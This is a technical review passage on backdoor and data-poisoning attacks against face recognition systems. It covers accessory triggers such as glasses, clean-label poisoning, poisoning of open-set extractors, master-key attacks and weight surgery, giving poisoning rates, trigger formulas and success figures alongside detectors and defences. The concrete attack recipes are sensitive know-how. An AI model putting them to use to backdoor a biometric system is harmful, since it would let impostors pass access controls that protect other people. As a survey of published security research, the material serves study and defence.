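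All these tests used photographs with digitally added glasses, and none included an antispoofer. They show that the update procedure is vulnerable in principle, but not that anyone could take over a real phone this way. The attack also requires finer control than ordinary impersonation, because each pair of glasses has to put the attacker's embedding in roughly the right place.

The proposed detector compares the directions of successive updates. For each new picture, it computes the vector from the average of the user's references to the new embedding, then the cosine of the angle between that vector and the previous one. Ordinary changes in pose or lighting tend to shift the embedding in different directions, while poisoned updates all shift it towards the attacker. If two successive vectors are too closely aligned, the system removes the suspicious pictures.

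Lovisotto and colleagues compared poisoned updates with more than a million legitimate ones. When the detector was set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, it was wrong in 5% to 8% of cases overall. The error rate rose to between 11% and 15% for users who put on glasses or sunglasses, because eyewear also shifts every picture in a consistent direction. With the average-based matcher, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced pictures.

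The detector needs two updates to compare, so it cannot prevent an attack that succeeds at the first. Attacks on the closest-reference matcher succeeded at the first update in 38% to 61% of cases. An attacker who then stops sending disguised pictures might go unnoticed, so the choice of matcher matters as much as the detector.

### Whether these two attacks are backdoors

Neither FIBA nor the updating attack changes the extractor, which is why Le Roux and colleagues class FIBA as an adversarial example. Unnervik also writes that a backdoor requires altering the model first, but the thesis's table of backdoor attacks lists one that projects stripes of light onto the face, with "enrollment poisoning" as its injection method and a poisoning rate of 0%.

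FIBA can still reasonably be called a backdoor, because an insider prepares it in advance and the system works normally until someone wears the pattern.

The name fits the updating attack better. When the matcher is a small classifier trained on the stored references, the attacker is poisoning a trained model, although that model covers only one user. After the attack, the attacker's own face is the trigger, as in weight surgery.

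The repair depends on where the attacker got access. Restoring the victim's original references ends an updating attack. Deleting the insider's record ends that FIBA attack, but the extractor will still give similar embeddings to people who wear such a pattern, so another insider could repeat the attack. If the extractor contains a backdoor, the operator has to repair or replace it, regardless of what is in the database.

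### Evidence from real systems

The evidence for all these channels comes from research. Researchers have mostly attacked models that they trained or downloaded themselves. FIBA is the main exception, since its tests included commercial services and devices, but the insiders and attackers were volunteers.

As of 2024, Unnervik knew of no case in which a backdoor had been found in the weights of a model in real use. Malicious code, which is separate from the weights, has been found in model files. The security firm JFrog found about a hundred models on Hugging Face whose files could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them, though researchers may have uploaded some of these as experiments. To counter this risk, Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a format for storing weights that cannot contain such code. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because that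 backdoor consists only of numbers.

A backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Unnervik thinks someone may have already published such models without anyone being able to prove it.

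## Poisoned training images that make an accessory unlock an identity

An attacker who can add a few dozen photographs to a training set can make a face recognition model identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one chosen person. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017, assuming an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. Their example was a dishonest member of the team that collects training pictures for a company replacing staff badges with face recognition.

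### How the attack works

The attacker chooses a target, such as an employee with access to most rooms, then adds an accessory to photographs of many other people and labels those photographs with the target's name. After the company trains its model on these photographs along with the ordinary ones, anyone who wears the accessory in front of the camera gets the target's access.

The people in the poisoned pictures need not have worn the accessory, because the attacker can paste an image of it onto their faces. Chen and colleagues describe the pasting with a formula for each pixel:

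x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x, where the accessory covers the pixel

x′ = x, everywhere else

Here x is the pixel's value in the original photograph, k is its value in the image of the accessory, and x′ is the result. The mask determines which pixels the accessory covers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how opaque the accessory is. Suppose a patch of skin has a red value of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the frame of the glasses has a red value of 50. With α = 1, the frame replaces the skin and the value becomes 50. With α = 0.2, it becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170, which leaves only a faint shadow on the face.

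The accessory can have a different α in the training pictures than during the attack. A faint accessory in the training pictures is harder for a human checker to notice, while real glasses worn during the attack are always opaque. This mismatch need not harm the attack, because a more opaque trigger at test time worked better in these experiments. If the mask covers the whole picture, the same formula blends a pattern across it, but the attacker then has to edit the image at the time of the attack.

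### Why the model learns the accessory

Training reduces the network's total loss over all the training pictures. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write this total for a poisoned training set as two sums:

total loss = Σ loss(clean picture, true name) + Σ loss(poisoned picture, target's name)

The training procedure does not distinguish between the two sums. To reduce the second, the model has to give one name to photographs of many different people. Their faces have little in common, but they all wear the same glasses, so the easiest solution is to respond to the glasses. This barely increases the first sum, because hardly anyone in the clean photographs wears that pair.

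Machine learning researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right label in the training data but has no real connection to that label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, treats backdoor triggers as shortcuts that someone has planted on purpose.

A network may learn the poisoned pictures first if the accessory is an easy solution, but fast learning is not a dependable sign of an accessory attack. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with a tenth of the pictures poisoned. In every case, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* found the same in most of its tests. The exceptions involved the basic BadNets method, which adds a fixed pattern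 and changes the label. With BadNets, the network sometimes learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones, although the backdoor still worked in the end. Accessory attacks are closely related to BadNets, so the same may happen with them.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) helps explain why so few pictures are enough. Seddik and Seddik calculated how strong a trigger must be at a given poisoning rate π, using a very small model that can be solved exactly. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it can form a new feature during training, as modern networks do, the strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth of its value then requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times for fixed features. In both cases, accuracy on clean data hardly changes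 when π is small. Networks that learn features also needed weaker triggers in experiments on pictures of digits, clothing and objects, but none of the experiments used faces.

### Fifty-seven pictures among 600,000

Chen and colleagues used YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of video frames. After they removed people with fewer than 100 images, the dataset contained 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch to identify those people. Without poisoning, its predictions were correct for 97.83% of test images. They counted an attack as successful only if the model assigned the target identity a probability above 0.85.

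Their simplest attack uses a single photograph as the trigger. They made five copies of one person's picture, added slight random noise to each (at most 5 steps up or down on the 255-step scale) and labelled the copies as someone else. In ten repetitions, the trained model gave the false name to the original picture and to all 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The new copies were nearly identical to those in training, so the result shows that the network can memorise one photograph with a wrong name, but not that it would give the same false name to a new photograph of that person from another angle.

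An accessory works on many faces but needs more poisoned pictures. With medium-sized opaque glasses, 57 poisoned pictures (rounded to "around 50" in the paper's abstract) gave an attack success rate of around 90% for both purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

The 57 poisoned pictures are about one in ten thousand of the whole collection, but a much larger share of the target's pictures. The average person in the collection had fewer than 470, so the poisoned ones would make up more than a tenth of those under an average target's name. Chen and colleagues drew 90 pictures per person in each pass through the data, to stop people with many pictures from dominating the training. About ten of the 90 drawn for an average target would show the glasses. Someone who looked through the target's pictures would therefore have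 a good chance of noticing the attack.

The success of fainter glasses depends on their design. At α = 0.2, 57 poisoned pictures with medium or large purple sunglasses gave an attack success rate above 90%. The same number with large black frames gave only 7.25%, and 115 with medium black frames gave 22.13%. With 577 pictures, every design exceeded 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they change a larger area around the eyes.

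They repeated the tests on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities. They retrained only the last layer on the poisoned data. Opaque medium sunglasses needed 230 pictures to reach 93%, and faint ones needed 1,154 to reach 95%. Keeping the earlier layers clean made this attack harder but did not prevent it.

Other researchers have reproduced the result. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on a backdoor defence, put sunglasses on pictures of 180 people and reported a 100% success rate, with 97.8% accuracy on clean pictures. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, backdoored 50 models, each with a different pair of sunglasses, hat, bow tie, mask or false moustache as the trigger. On average, the success rate was 99% and accuracy on clean pictures was 98%. They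 also built ten models that respond only to two objects together, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie. Both papers used the same network and the same source of pictures as Chen and colleagues, so they are better evidence that the attack is repeatable than that it is general.

### The same attack with real glasses

In all the results so far, researchers pasted the glasses onto photographs. To test real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, once in black sunglasses and once in red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. For each test, they left one friend out. They added the other four friends' 20 pictures in one of the two pairs to the training set under the target's name, along with up to 180 pictures of other people with faint glasses edited in. They then tested the model on the left-out friend's five pictures in the same pair.

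With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for two of the friends to succeed every time, but 200 were not enough for the other three to do so. The reading glasses were less effective. After 80 poisoned pictures, each friend succeeded with at least one of their five test pictures (20%). Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a severe threat, because an attacker needs only one angle that works. However, the sample is very small, and an attacker at a door would first have to find that angle.

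Opaque glasses in the edited training pictures worked better than faint ones, so making the trigger harder for human checkers to notice weakens the attack. VGG-Face had resisted the pasted sunglasses better than DeepID, but it gave no extra protection against real glasses. On VGG-Face, one friend in reading glasses succeeded every time after only 20 poisoned pictures, whereas 200 had not been enough on DeepID.

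### Seven objects on ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues regarded these results as mixed and ran a larger test with real objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They started from three networks trained on faces and adjusted the last two layers to choose among the ten volunteers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger and were labelled as the target. Each figure below is an average over ten models, each with a different volunteer as the target. Accuracy on clean photographs is in brackets.

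| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

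Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, but some also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Clean models scored 99% to 100% on these pictures. On DenseNet and ResNet50, the stickers and tattoos reduced this to between 90% and 93%, a drop an owner might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Sunglasses left accuracy almost unchanged on all three networks.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker must poison 15% to 25% of the training data, far more than the one in ten thousand that Chen and colleagues needed. The absolute numbers are closer, since Wenger and colleagues had about 430 clean training pictures and so needed roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. The rates differ mainly because Chen and colleagues' training set was over a thousand times larger.

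They also tested an attacker who controls only part of the data. They added their ten volunteers to a collection of 65 public figures and chose one of those figures as the target. The attacker poisoned only a quarter of their own contribution. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the bandana and both tattoos at least 97%, the stickers 85% and the tape 68%. In smaller tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

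The backdoors mostly still worked when images were blurred, compressed or noisy, especially with the two largest objects. The bandana triggered the backdoor in 95% of stills from new phone videos. Training pictures with pasted-on sunglasses and bandanas also produced backdoors that responded to the real objects, so the attacker does not need to photograph anyone.

These success rates are higher and more consistent than those of Chen and colleagues, partly because the test was easier. Wenger and colleagues tested each model on new photographs of the ten volunteers who appeared in its training data, whereas Chen and colleagues tested theirs on a face the model had never seen. The face of an outsider who puts on the glasses would also be new to the model.

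### Where the object sits

The earrings did much worse than the tattoos, which are about as small, so size alone cannot explain their failure. Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings' position was the cause. They used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a decision, and found that the earring model still relied on the middle of the face. They then moved the objects digitally and trained new models. With the earrings in the middle of the face, VGG16 reached a success rate of 99% and an accuracy of 100%. With the bandana or the sunglasses moved to the neck, success fell to 72% and 81%, respectively.

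The results for the other two networks are more complicated. On DenseNet, sunglasses on the neck still succeeded every time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to 82%. A bandana there succeeded 95% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 64%. Wenger and colleagues think a model that makes little use of the object links the target's name to facial features that happen to occur in the poisoned pictures, and so mistakes ordinary people for the target. Some successful attacks with objects off the face may therefore have had little to do with the object.

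How much position matters may also depend on how much of the network the victim retrains. These models kept nearly all the layers that earlier training had tuned to faces, and those layers may pass on little information about an earlobe. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, studied a different kind of trigger, a square pattern that its designers had computed from the network itself. It worked best on pictures where it did not touch the face, though these tended to show small faces that the clean model also recognised poorly. The rule that a trigger must sit on the face therefore seems to hold for everyday objects but not for every pattern.

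Their square also became much less effective when they shifted it, shrank it or covered part of it. Glasses have an advantage here because the nose and ears hold them in almost the same place on every wearer.

### When the labels must stay correct

The attacks above are poison-label attacks, so anyone who compares the faces with the names can spot the altered pictures. A clean-label attacker avoids this by altering only pictures of the target.

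The obvious clean-label attack is to add correctly labelled photographs of the target in sunglasses. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tried this with ten volunteers. They chose five pairs of people, and in each pair the first person was meant to pass as the second. Up to a tenth of the second person's training pictures showed the sunglasses. The attack never succeeded for four of the five pairs. This fits the shortcut explanation, because the target's face is already enough to predict the name in these pictures, so the model gains almost nothing by responding to the sunglasses.

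For the fifth pair, the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time. Even with no pictures added to the training data, the first person in sunglasses passed as the second 26% of the time. Dao and colleagues believe this happened because the target's ordinary eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses, so the clean data already linked the sunglasses weakly to the target. An attacker could look for targets whose eyeglasses resemble the chosen accessory.

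Dao and colleagues got much better results with a more elaborate version, which made small computed changes to the target's pictures and included no visible sunglasses. With the larger of two limits on the size of these changes, the attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time across all five pairs. With the smaller limit, success ranged from 0% to 98%. The attacker in these tests knew the design of the victim's network and needed photographs of the first person in the sunglasses. Among other accessories, a false beard worked 71% of the time for one pair and 98% for another, while earrings again did badly, at 11% and 2%.

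Clean-label poisoning is therefore possible with worn objects, but it requires more knowledge and skill than pasting glasses onto faces. It also gave access to only one person, while the poison-label attacks were designed to work for anyone.

### Objects that set off the backdoor by accident

Objects similar to the trigger may also activate the backdoor, so an unwitting wearer could expose it. Wenger and colleagues measured this risk by photographing volunteers in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery.

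The bandana backdoor was very imprecise. More than half of the 26 accessories set it off more than 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that set it off most often. The same accessories set off the sunglasses backdoor about 20% of the time on average. Wenger and colleagues then tested the sunglasses backdoor with 15 other pairs of sunglasses, and only one ever set it off.

The researchers traced this difference to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their ordinary pictures. Those pictures were correctly labeled, so the model had to learn that glasses in general do not indicate the target. After the researchers removed the three volunteers and retrained the models, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average success rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

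An attacker can produce the same effect on purpose by adding counterexamples. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled these pictures correctly and retrained the bandana models. This made accidental activations much rarer but did not eliminate them. The eyeglass result also means that an owner who collects varied training pictures may unknowingly make a backdoor more precise, and so less likely to be noticed.

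Chen and colleagues reported no accidental activations when they tried other glasses. Their 1,283 people probably included many glasses wearers, who would have had the same effect as the three volunteers. Raj and colleagues used the same source of pictures and the same type of network but got a different result. For each backdoored model, they searched a second collection of accessories, similar but not identical to the attacker's. For 92% of the models, they found an accessory that made the model identify more than 80% of faces as the target.

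The two results are compatible because Raj and colleagues searched for the most effective object and pasted it where it worked best, and a random visitor would rarely do as well. In about half of ten clean models, the same search also found such an object for at least one of the people the model could name. Some accessories can evidently mislead a face classifier that nobody has poisoned, so one strange match involving a hat does not prove there is a backdoor.

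Dao and colleagues also found large differences between objects. Lookalikes of their false beard set off the backdoor 51% of the time, but other sunglasses did so less than 1% of the time. Even if a backdoor responds only to one model of glasses, everyone who buys that model can trigger it in an all-to-one attack, which is why Dao and colleagues consider such attacks of little practical use. An attacker needs an object that few other people wear but that no guard would find odd.

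### Models with a fixed list of people

Chen et al. and Wenger et al. attacked closed-set models, where the accessory only has to activate the target's output. Le Roux et al. consider this set-up unrealistic.

The limitation matters most for the tests on pretrained networks. In the VGG-Face experiments, the poisoned images changed only the last layer, which assigns an identity to each face. A developer who turned that network into a feature extractor for open-set recognition would remove both this layer and the backdoor.

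## Poisoning models that must recognise strangers

An open-set extractor is trained with a last layer that holds one vector for each person in the training data. Developers discard this layer after training, so a backdoor survives only if the poisoned pictures change the embeddings that the remaining layers produce for faces.

Suppose the training data includes a person called Anna, and an attacker adds glasses to photographs of many other people and labels them "Anna". The network can fit these pictures in two ways. It can adjust Anna's direction in the last layer to respond to the glasses, in which case the developer unknowingly discards the backdoor when discarding that layer after training. Or it can learn to move the embedding of anyone wearing those glasses towards Anna's direction, including strangers.

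Even in the second case, the attacker has only made people in glasses resemble Anna. She may be just a name in a training set, and the company that buys the extractor has never enrolled her. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker deals with this by choosing a victim whose pictures are in the training data, and only one chosen impostor can use the trigger. An all-to-one attack relies on an enrolled accomplice instead. A master face attack is meant to work without an accomplice or a victim from the training data.

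The loss function affects how tightly the extractor groups faces, including triggered ones. Le Roux and colleagues used three large-margin losses, SphereFace, ArcFace and CosFace. If φ is the angle between a face and its own person's direction, these losses replace cos φ with cos(m₁φ + m₂) − m₃. SphereFace multiplies the angle by m₁, ArcFace adds m₂ to it, and CosFace subtracts m₃ from the cosine. For a face at 50 degrees, cos φ is 0.64. An ArcFace margin of 30 degrees lowers this to cos 80°, or 0.17, and a CosFace margin of 0.35 lowers it to 0.29. The same margin applies to a poisoned picture labelled "Anna" as to any other, so a large-margin loss should also pack triggered faces closely together.

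### A master key for networks that compare two photographs

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) presented the first attack on the open-set problem, one that avoided the embedding. The backdoored model accepts one particular person as anyone who is enrolled. The trigger is that person's own face, so the attacker wears nothing special and does not need to know who will enrol.

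The attack targeted a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and outputs the probability that they show the same person. Two identical branches each turn one photograph into 1,792 numbers. The network takes the absolute difference between each pair of corresponding numbers and passes the differences through two more layers, which produce the probability. A probability above 0.5 counts as a match.

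Such a network trains on pairs of photographs labelled "same" or "different". To poison a pair, Guo and colleagues replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same". They poisoned between 1% and 3% of more than 20 million pairs, which is over 200,000 pairs even at the lowest rate. They made all the poisoned pairs using ten photographs of the attacker.

Three of the researchers took turns as the attacker. The tests used three new photographs of each researcher, taken with different cameras, lighting and poses. The network compared each photograph with one picture of each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, none of whom were in the training data.

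| Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Success with one photograph | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 93.5–94.3% | 56–79% | 84–86% |
| 2% | 93.1–94.3% | 82–97% | 95–99% |
| 3% | 93.2–94.4% | 85–98% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 3%, the least successful photograph was a side view. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, most of which showed that attacker from the front.

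The attacker in this study runs the training and decides which pairs the network trains on and how to label them. The attack would be harder for someone who only supplies pictures labelled with names, because the trainer normally forms the pairs from those names. The supplier would have to label the attacker's photographs with the names of a great many people.

The result also provides little evidence about extractors that use cosine similarity. The researchers started from a network that others had already trained on faces, froze its two branches and trained only the layers that compare their outputs, so the backdoor is entirely in those layers. A system that measures the angle between two embeddings has no such layers, so the backdoor would not carry over. The network was also a weak recogniser by current standards. The five clean extractors that Le Roux and colleagues trained scored between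 98.9% and 99.8% on the same benchmark.

### One impostor and one victim

Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, put a backdoor into the embedding using only poisoned pictures. They needed backdoored extractors to test a detection method. For each one, they picked an impostor and a victim at random from the people in the training data, then trained the extractor to identify the impostor as the victim only when a pattern appeared in the impostor's picture.

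In one example, a picture of Bruce Lee is at a distance of 1.32 from one of Rowan Atkinson, and the system treats two pictures as the same person if the distance is below 0.25. Adding a checkerboard pattern to Lee's picture reduces the distance to 0.19, so the system accepts Lee as Atkinson.

The backdoor succeeded 98.7% of the time on average with a large checkerboard as the trigger, but only 39.4% with a small square. The results for the small square had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so some extractors learned the backdoor and others barely did. Unnervik and colleagues explain that the extractor has to give very different embeddings to two nearly identical pictures of the impostor, one with the square and one without. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 86% to 84% with either pattern.

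An image supplier could carry out this attack, but only against a victim chosen in advance whose pictures are in the training set. That might work against a celebrity, whose photographs are in many public collections. It doesn't help an attacker who wants to enter a building but doesn't know who will work there. Le Roux and colleagues class one-to-one attacks as closed-set for this reason, although the extractor itself can be used on people outside the training set.

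### Changing the loss

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested the older poisoning attacks and found that they worked on simple classifiers but performed poorly in open-set recognition.

The researchers poisoned networks that learned to tell apart 5 to 100 people, then used them to compare strangers. With edited-in sunglasses as the trigger, 100 people in the training data and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the four networks they tried missed between 30% and 93% of the matches that the backdoor should have produced. But the networks also rejected between 58% and 77% of genuine pairs, so they were too inaccurate to deploy anyway.

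In some cases the backdoor worked well but ordinary recognition was poor. One network trained with ArcFace on 25 people missed only 10% of the backdoor matches when the trigger was a hat, but rejected 67% of genuine pairs. Learning to separate a few dozen people gives a network little training in telling strangers apart. These experiments therefore show that the closed-set recipe fails, but they don't show that poisoned data cannot corrupt an extractor.

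Voth and colleagues solved the problem with a new loss function, which they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. An earlier bachelor's thesis by one of them, Dane (2023), *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, describes a function of this kind as having two parts:

total loss = loss for normal behaviour without the trigger + loss for the malicious match with the trigger

The first part penalises the extractor if the attack damages ordinary recognition, which the closed-set method failed to preserve. The second penalises it if the trigger does not produce the intended match. Dane reports that the method is highly effective on open-set systems. However, the attacker must run the training or retrain a finished model before the customer receives it.

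### Poisoned pictures alone

Le Roux and colleagues asked whether an all-to-one attack needs that much control. They altered only the training data and left the large-margin losses unchanged. Unlike the small classifiers that failed, their extractors were trained on MS1MV2, which contains about 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people, so the extractors had to remain good at telling people apart.

The experiments used five network designs: GhostFaceNet with the SphereFace loss, IRSE50 and RobFaceNet with ArcFace, and MobileFaceNet and ResNet50 with CosFace. One trigger was a 15 by 15 pixel patch of random colours in the bottom right corner of the face. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. Another trigger was faint stripes across the whole face. The MobileFaceNet experiments also used a mask pattern from FIBA, the enrolment attack.

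The poison-label version added the trigger to pictures of random people and relabelled them all as one target. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the attack success rate was 100.0% for every design and trigger on all seven test sets. Both people in each comparison carried the trigger, and neither was in the extractor's training data, so the extractor had learned to respond to the trigger on any face.

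The attack had little effect on ordinary recognition in most cases. At a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, the patch backdoor raised MobileFaceNet's false rejection rate from 15.3% to 20.1%, which a careful owner might notice. For the other four designs, the rate rose by less than two percentage points or fell. The backdoored extractors had received 70 more passes of training than the clean ones, so the improvements don't show that poisoning is harmless.

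Correct labels made the attack much less reliable. The trigger appears only on pictures of the target, at a poisoning rate of 30%, which is presumably a share of the target's own pictures, since no one person accounts for nearly that much of the collection. The patch succeeded at most 7.3% of the time on the four designs that trained properly; IRSE50 failed to train. The stripes succeeded between 6% and 84% of the time, depending on the design and the test set. As with correctly labelled sunglasses on a classifier, the network gains little by learning the trigger.

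The mask pattern is an apparent exception because it succeeded every time with correct labels, but the poisoning may have added almost nothing. Its designers computed the pattern to make clean extractors confuse its wearers with one another. When Le Roux and colleagues placed MobileFaceNet in a complete system, the clean version matched 97.1% of the pairs that reached it wearing a FIBA pattern, and the version poisoned with correct labels matched 97.5%.

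These tests leave open whether an all-to-one attack always needs an accomplice. Training pulls the embeddings of triggered faces and of the target's ordinary face towards the same direction. If the attacker slipped a real employee's photographs into the training set and made her the target, a stranger with the trigger might match her normal enrolment picture. The one-to-one results suggest this could work, but Le Roux and colleagues measured success only between strangers.

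### Why one face cannot match everyone

A master face attack would remove the need for an accomplice, but a good embedding space limits how many people one face can match. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four employees have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). An attacker at (½, ½, ½, ½) has a similarity of 0.5 to each and so matches all four. If the space has more dimensions and a fifth employee's embedding is perpendicular to the other four, the attacker's similarity to it is 0. To get closer to the fifth employee, the attacker has to move away from the others.

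If several people's embeddings are perpendicular to one another, the squares of one face's similarities to them add up to at most 1. With a match threshold of t, a single face can therefore match at most 1/t² of these people, which is four at a threshold of 0.5 and eleven at 0.3.

Strangers' embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, which helps the attacker a little. If any two people in a large group have a similarity of c, an embedding in the middle of the group has a similarity of about √c to each of them. For c = 0.04 this is 0.2, which is too low for most thresholds. A master face could match everyone at 0.5 only if the extractor gave any two strangers a similarity of 0.25, and such an extractor would be poor at telling people apart.

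Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways of making a master face. An image supplier could use the first, which adds the trigger to random pictures and shuffles their names. The second keeps the names correct but requires control of the training, because it adds a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (average distance between clean and triggered embeddings)

The number λ is the weight of the extra term. Minimising this term moves triggered faces towards the middle of the clean ones, the position calculated above.

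Neither method worked well, and even the highest success rate, 15.2%, probably overstates the effect of the backdoor. That rate came from GhostFaceNet, the weakest of the five designs at ordinary recognition, on a test set that compares frontal views with profiles. The clean version of GhostFaceNet already misjudged 7.7% of the pairs in that set. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the attack on the same backdoored extractor succeeded 0.9% of the time. Le Roux and colleagues also note that the highest rates came from the models that had trained least successfully, as one would expect from the geometry.

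With shuffled names, triggered faces on MobileFaceNet and ResNet50 matched ordinary ones at most 0.1% of the time but, oddly, nearly always matched each other. This is probably because the network cannot predict a random name, so its best response is to give every triggered face the same neutral embedding, far from any real person's.

### How few poisoned pictures are enough

The main experiments with changed labels poisoned 5% of the training pictures, or about 290,000. Le Roux and colleagues then lowered this poisoning rate step by step, using MobileFaceNet, the patch and changed labels. The network trained in batches of 1,024 pictures, adjusting its weights after each batch. The two middle columns below follow from the rate and the batch size, assuming the pictures arrive in random order.

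| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures per batch, on average | Batches with none | Attack success rate on seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | practically none | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | under 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.6% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 36% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 60% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack works almost perfectly with one poisoned picture every two batches and fails with one every ten. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure to the network forgetting the backdoor. When too many batches pass without a poisoned picture, training on ordinary pictures undoes what the network learned from the last poisoned one, so the backdoor never builds up.

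This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. At a rate of 0.0005, only about 40% of batches contain any poisoned pictures, yet the attack is not weakened at all, so some gaps are evidently harmless. At 0.0001, the share of such batches drops to about 10%, but the total number of poisoned pictures also falls, from roughly 2,900 to 580. The network may need more than 580 examples to learn a small patch in the corner.

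Changing the batch size would separate the two explanations. With batches of 5,120 pictures, a rate of 0.0001 would again give one poisoned picture for every two batches, and the total would stay at 580. If forgetting is the cause, the attack should start working again. The researchers did not report such a test, and they did not try any rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005, where the change happens.

There are other reasons not to treat 0.0001 as a safe level. The attack did slightly worse at 0.001 than at 0.0005, which suggests results vary by a few points between training runs. The researchers also started from an extractor already trained on clean data, and a network trained on the poisoned pictures from the beginning might respond differently. Chen and colleagues needed only about one poisoned picture in ten thousand to make glasses work as a trigger on a classifier, though glasses cover much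 more of the face than the patch does.

Le Roux and colleagues nevertheless use the result to recommend training on many people and limiting the number of pictures of each. All the poisoned pictures in this attack carry the target's name, so a rate of 0.0005 would put about 2,900 of them under one name, while the average person in the collection has fewer than 70 pictures. A limit of 500 pictures per person would keep the rate for a single target below 0.0001. The experiment also leaves open whether an attacker could get around the limit by spreading the same trigger over several names.

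## Editing weights so that the model errs only on chosen people

Weight surgery, which Zehavi and colleagues published in January 2023, uses one short calculation to change the weights in the last layer of a trained extractor. The extractor then errs on ordinary photographs of one or two chosen people and works almost as well as before on everyone else. The attack requires no poisoned pictures, extra training or accessories.

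### The attacker's position

Zehavi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and photographs of the targets, but of no other faces. The attacker edits only the last layer, adds no neurons and runs no optimisation. The attacker does not know what threshold the operator will set or who will enrol, and does not control the photographs the system later compares.

Someone who holds the weights could do far more than this, so these limits mainly show how little the attack requires. Editing only the last layer also makes the attack easier to disguise. Many developers fine-tune a public face recognition model by retraining only its last layers for their own task. An attacker could download a public model, edit it and upload the result as a fine-tuned version that does better on some task. Customers may also assume that such a limited change cannot hide a backdoor.

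Checking the file gives limited protection against this disguise. *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), a paper on detecting weight surgery, considers a customer who compares the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the original's. The hashes will differ anyway if someone has openly fine-tuned the model, and an attacker can make the edit at the same time as a regular update. Even when the hash does reveal tampering, it doesn't show which people the attacker chose.

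### Identity as the trigger

Weight surgery can plant either a shattered class, which hides one person, or merged classes, which make two people match. ("Class" here means all the pictures of one person.) If M(x₁, x₂) is 1 when the edited model declares a match and 0 when it does not, the attacker's goals are:

shattered class: average of M(x₁, x₂) ≈ 0, for two photographs of the chosen person

merged classes: average of M(x₁, x₂) ≈ 1, for one photograph of each chosen person

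For pairs of photographs of other people, the average should stay where it was.

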